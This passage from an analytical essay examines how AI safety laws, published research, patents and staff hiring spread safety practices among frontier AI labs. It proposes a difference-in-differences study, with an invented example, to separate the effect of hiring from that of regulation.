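California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that the New York law will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and make them report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

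These laws require every large developer to have a written framework, regardless of whom it hires. They also make the norms in that framework partly enforceable. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

This gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab's framework says a second team will repeat every worrying test, and another's says the lab "may consider" repeating it. If both skip the second test before a launch, only the first lab has clearly broken its framework, so its lawyers might recommend the weaker wording next time. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" in most of the frameworks they scored, even for decisions as important as pausing development.

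European rules specify more of the content. The code of practice that METR quotes calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. Developers still have to work out how to measure these levels. Mistral has signed the code, but it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index and received a failing grade.

An Illinois law, SB 315, may do more to spread methods. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who examines several labs could recognise a weak test at one because she has seen a better one at another. Confidentiality would limit what she could tell the lab about the better test, but she could still refuse to approve the weak one.

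The timing of recent changes suggests that laws influence companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These five companies have very different hiring records, so shared deadlines explain the timing better than the arrival of particular people does.

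### What publications show

Published research could show which ideas were available to a lab before it hired anyone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

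Many papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided each paper's credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper. On this measure the companies produced 255 safety papers and the universities 438. Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Many people who have never worked with these companies evidently read about their methods. The citation totals don't show whether those readers work at competing labs, or whether they used the methods or only cited them.

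The citation counts are also rough. The dataset is missing the usual record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for generative AI papers, 17,709, by almost three quarters.

These papers barely cover much of a lab's routine safety work. Most of the companies' safety research concerned alignment or testing before release, and only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which deployed products rely on every day. A lab trying to learn safety from the literature would find many ideas for tests but little about running a team that blocks harmful requests.

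Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of published generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind was protecting its commercial position and moving from pure research towards products. Commercial secrecy can't explain the whole fall, because output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The fall was also in generative AI papers as a whole, while research on alignment and testing grew over the same period.

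If labs do publish less, personal contact should become more important, because practices would spread less through papers. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the companies and the universities, even though they describe experts as constantly moving between the two. They did not count those moves, but their observation suggests that joint papers are a poor measure of contact, since a researcher can bring a university's methods to a company without writing a paper with her old colleagues.

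### Why few safety practices become patents

There is no standard count of AI safety patents. The classification system that the American and European patent offices share has categories for machine learning and computer security, but none for AI safety. Anyone counting them has to search by keyword, and the count depends heavily on which keywords they choose.

Strauss and colleagues had this problem with papers. Their search for terms such as "safety", "control", "risk" and "testing" kept about half of the collection, and a language model then filtered out roughly two thirds of what remained. The problem would probably be worse with patents, because a search for "safety" and "neural network" would also return patents on car brakes and factory robots.

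Many safety practices could not be patented. A rule that a bad test result delays a release is a management decision, and patent law generally excludes abstract ideas and pure business methods. Red teaming and two-person approval are too old to count as new inventions, although a particular automated version of either might qualify.

A lab may also not want to patent a practice even when it could. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, which would expose a secret set of test questions. A patent on a testing method would be hard to enforce, because competitors run their tests in private. And a company that wants others to adopt a safety method, as Anthropic did with its framework, gains nothing from the right to stop them.

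Patents would mostly cover safety features that customers use, such as content filters, but not the tests and decisions behind a release, so a lab with no safety patents may still be very careful.

### A study that could separate the channels

Meta's case shows why simply comparing a lab before and after hiring would mislead. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, and its grade in the Future of Life Institute's index then rose from D to D+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while its rank rose from sixth to fourth. The recruits may have helped, but Meta was also preparing for new laws and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. One of the two places Meta gained came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

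A better study would score specific practices at each lab every quarter. The index, with 37 indicators, is a useful start, but it appears only twice a year. Its seven reviewers can weight the indicators as they like, so a grade can change because a reviewer's priorities have changed. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how well companies protect model weights and that its approach may undervalue safety culture.

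Yes-or-no questions like those of Wang and colleagues would be easier to repeat consistently. Two people could score each practice separately, without knowing whom the lab had hired. They should look for evidence that the lab ran a test, such as results in the report published with a model, not just a promise in its framework.

The study would then date the arrival of safety staff and record what each had done before. Ruth would count as a possible source of biological testing because she ran such tests at a lab that already had them. She would not count as a source of weight security. This link between a person and a practice lets the study compare different practices within the same lab, as in this invented example with scores out of ten:

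| | Biological testing, before and after | Weight security, before and after | Extra rise in biological testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that hired Ruth | 2 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Similar labs that did not | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 |

Biological testing improved everywhere, perhaps because of a new paper or law. It improved by two points more at Ruth's lab, after subtracting the improvement in weight security, so two points is the estimate of her effect. With many labs and practices, the same difference-in-differences becomes an equation:

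Score = A + B + C + β × H + error

A is the lab's usual level for that practice, B is the industry's level for the practice in that quarter, and C is the lab's general level of care in that quarter. H is 1 if the lab has hired someone with experience of the practice, and 0 otherwise. β, the quantity of interest, is the improvement that goes with such a hire. A law that pushes every lab to test for biological risks affects B, and an accident that makes one lab more careful about everything affects C, so including both terms helps keep these changes from being mistaken for Ruth's effect.

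As in the patent studies, the lab might have hired Ruth because it had already decided to improve in her field, so the study should also examine the year before she arrived. If biological testing was already improving faster there than elsewhere, the lab would probably have gained some of the two points without her. A flat trend wouldn't rule out an earlier decision to improve, because a lab can approve a new testing programme and a new hire at the same meeting.

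If Ruth's new employer publishes the test and the comparison labs copy it, their scores will rise too, and the study will underestimate how far her move spread the practice. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording when each lab published a method or shared it through the forum. They could also check whether hiring matters more for labs outside the forum, which have fewer other ways to learn.

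### Layoffs and changes in the law

A sudden layoff would strengthen the study because neither the staff nor their next employers would have planned the move. Suppose a lab runs out of money and closes a team of 40 testers in London. Other labs still choose whom to hire, and those that hire the testers might have adopted the practices anyway. It would therefore be better to compare labs that already had a London office with labs that didn't, whether or not they hired anyone. If the closed team's specialities then improved more at the labs with London offices, while other practices did not, job moves would be a likely cause, but so would former colleagues meeting in London.

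A layoff is a good test only if it has nothing to do with the practices themselves. A lab that closes its safety team because it thinks testing is a waste of time may also influence what competitors think. OpenAI's three dismissals in October 2026 would therefore make a poor test.

A change in non-compete law could work in a similar way, as it did in Michigan. If Britain banned non-competes, Google DeepMind's London safety staff could join a competitor without waiting, and labs with London offices would be better placed to hire them. Researchers could check whether those labs then improved most in the practices where DeepMind had been ahead. A ban would also free people who build models, so those labs might become more capable and more cautious at the same time, and more capable models would give them more to test.

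New York's revenue threshold could help measure the effect of law. A developer with revenue just below $500 million can read the same papers and use the same tools as one just above it, but only the larger one must publish a framework under the RAISE Act. However, each side may have at most one or two companies close enough to the threshold to compare.

The small number of labs is the hardest problem to fix. Scoring 30 practices at nine labs in each of 12 quarters would produce 3,240 scores but far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because one decision by a chief executive can change many of a lab's practices at once.

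The strength of the study's evidence would depend partly on how many labs hired experienced testers. If four of nine labs did, there are 126 possible groups of four. If hiring had no effect and each group was equally likely to be the one that hired, the four labs that hired would also be the four that improved most only once in 126 times (0.8%), so that result would be fairly strong evidence of an effect. If only one lab hired, it would improve the most by chance one time in nine (11%), so even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence.

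Including smaller developers would enlarge the sample, but many of them don't run the tests in question. Counting teams within a large lab separately would enlarge it further, though these teams share leaders and talk to each other. Interviews could provide evidence that the scores can't, such as who first proposed a test, where that person had learned it and what the lab had planned before they arrived. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a 35-question survey, and five of the nine companies answered the latest one. The institute could add a question about where each practice came from and ask for a dated document supporting the answer.
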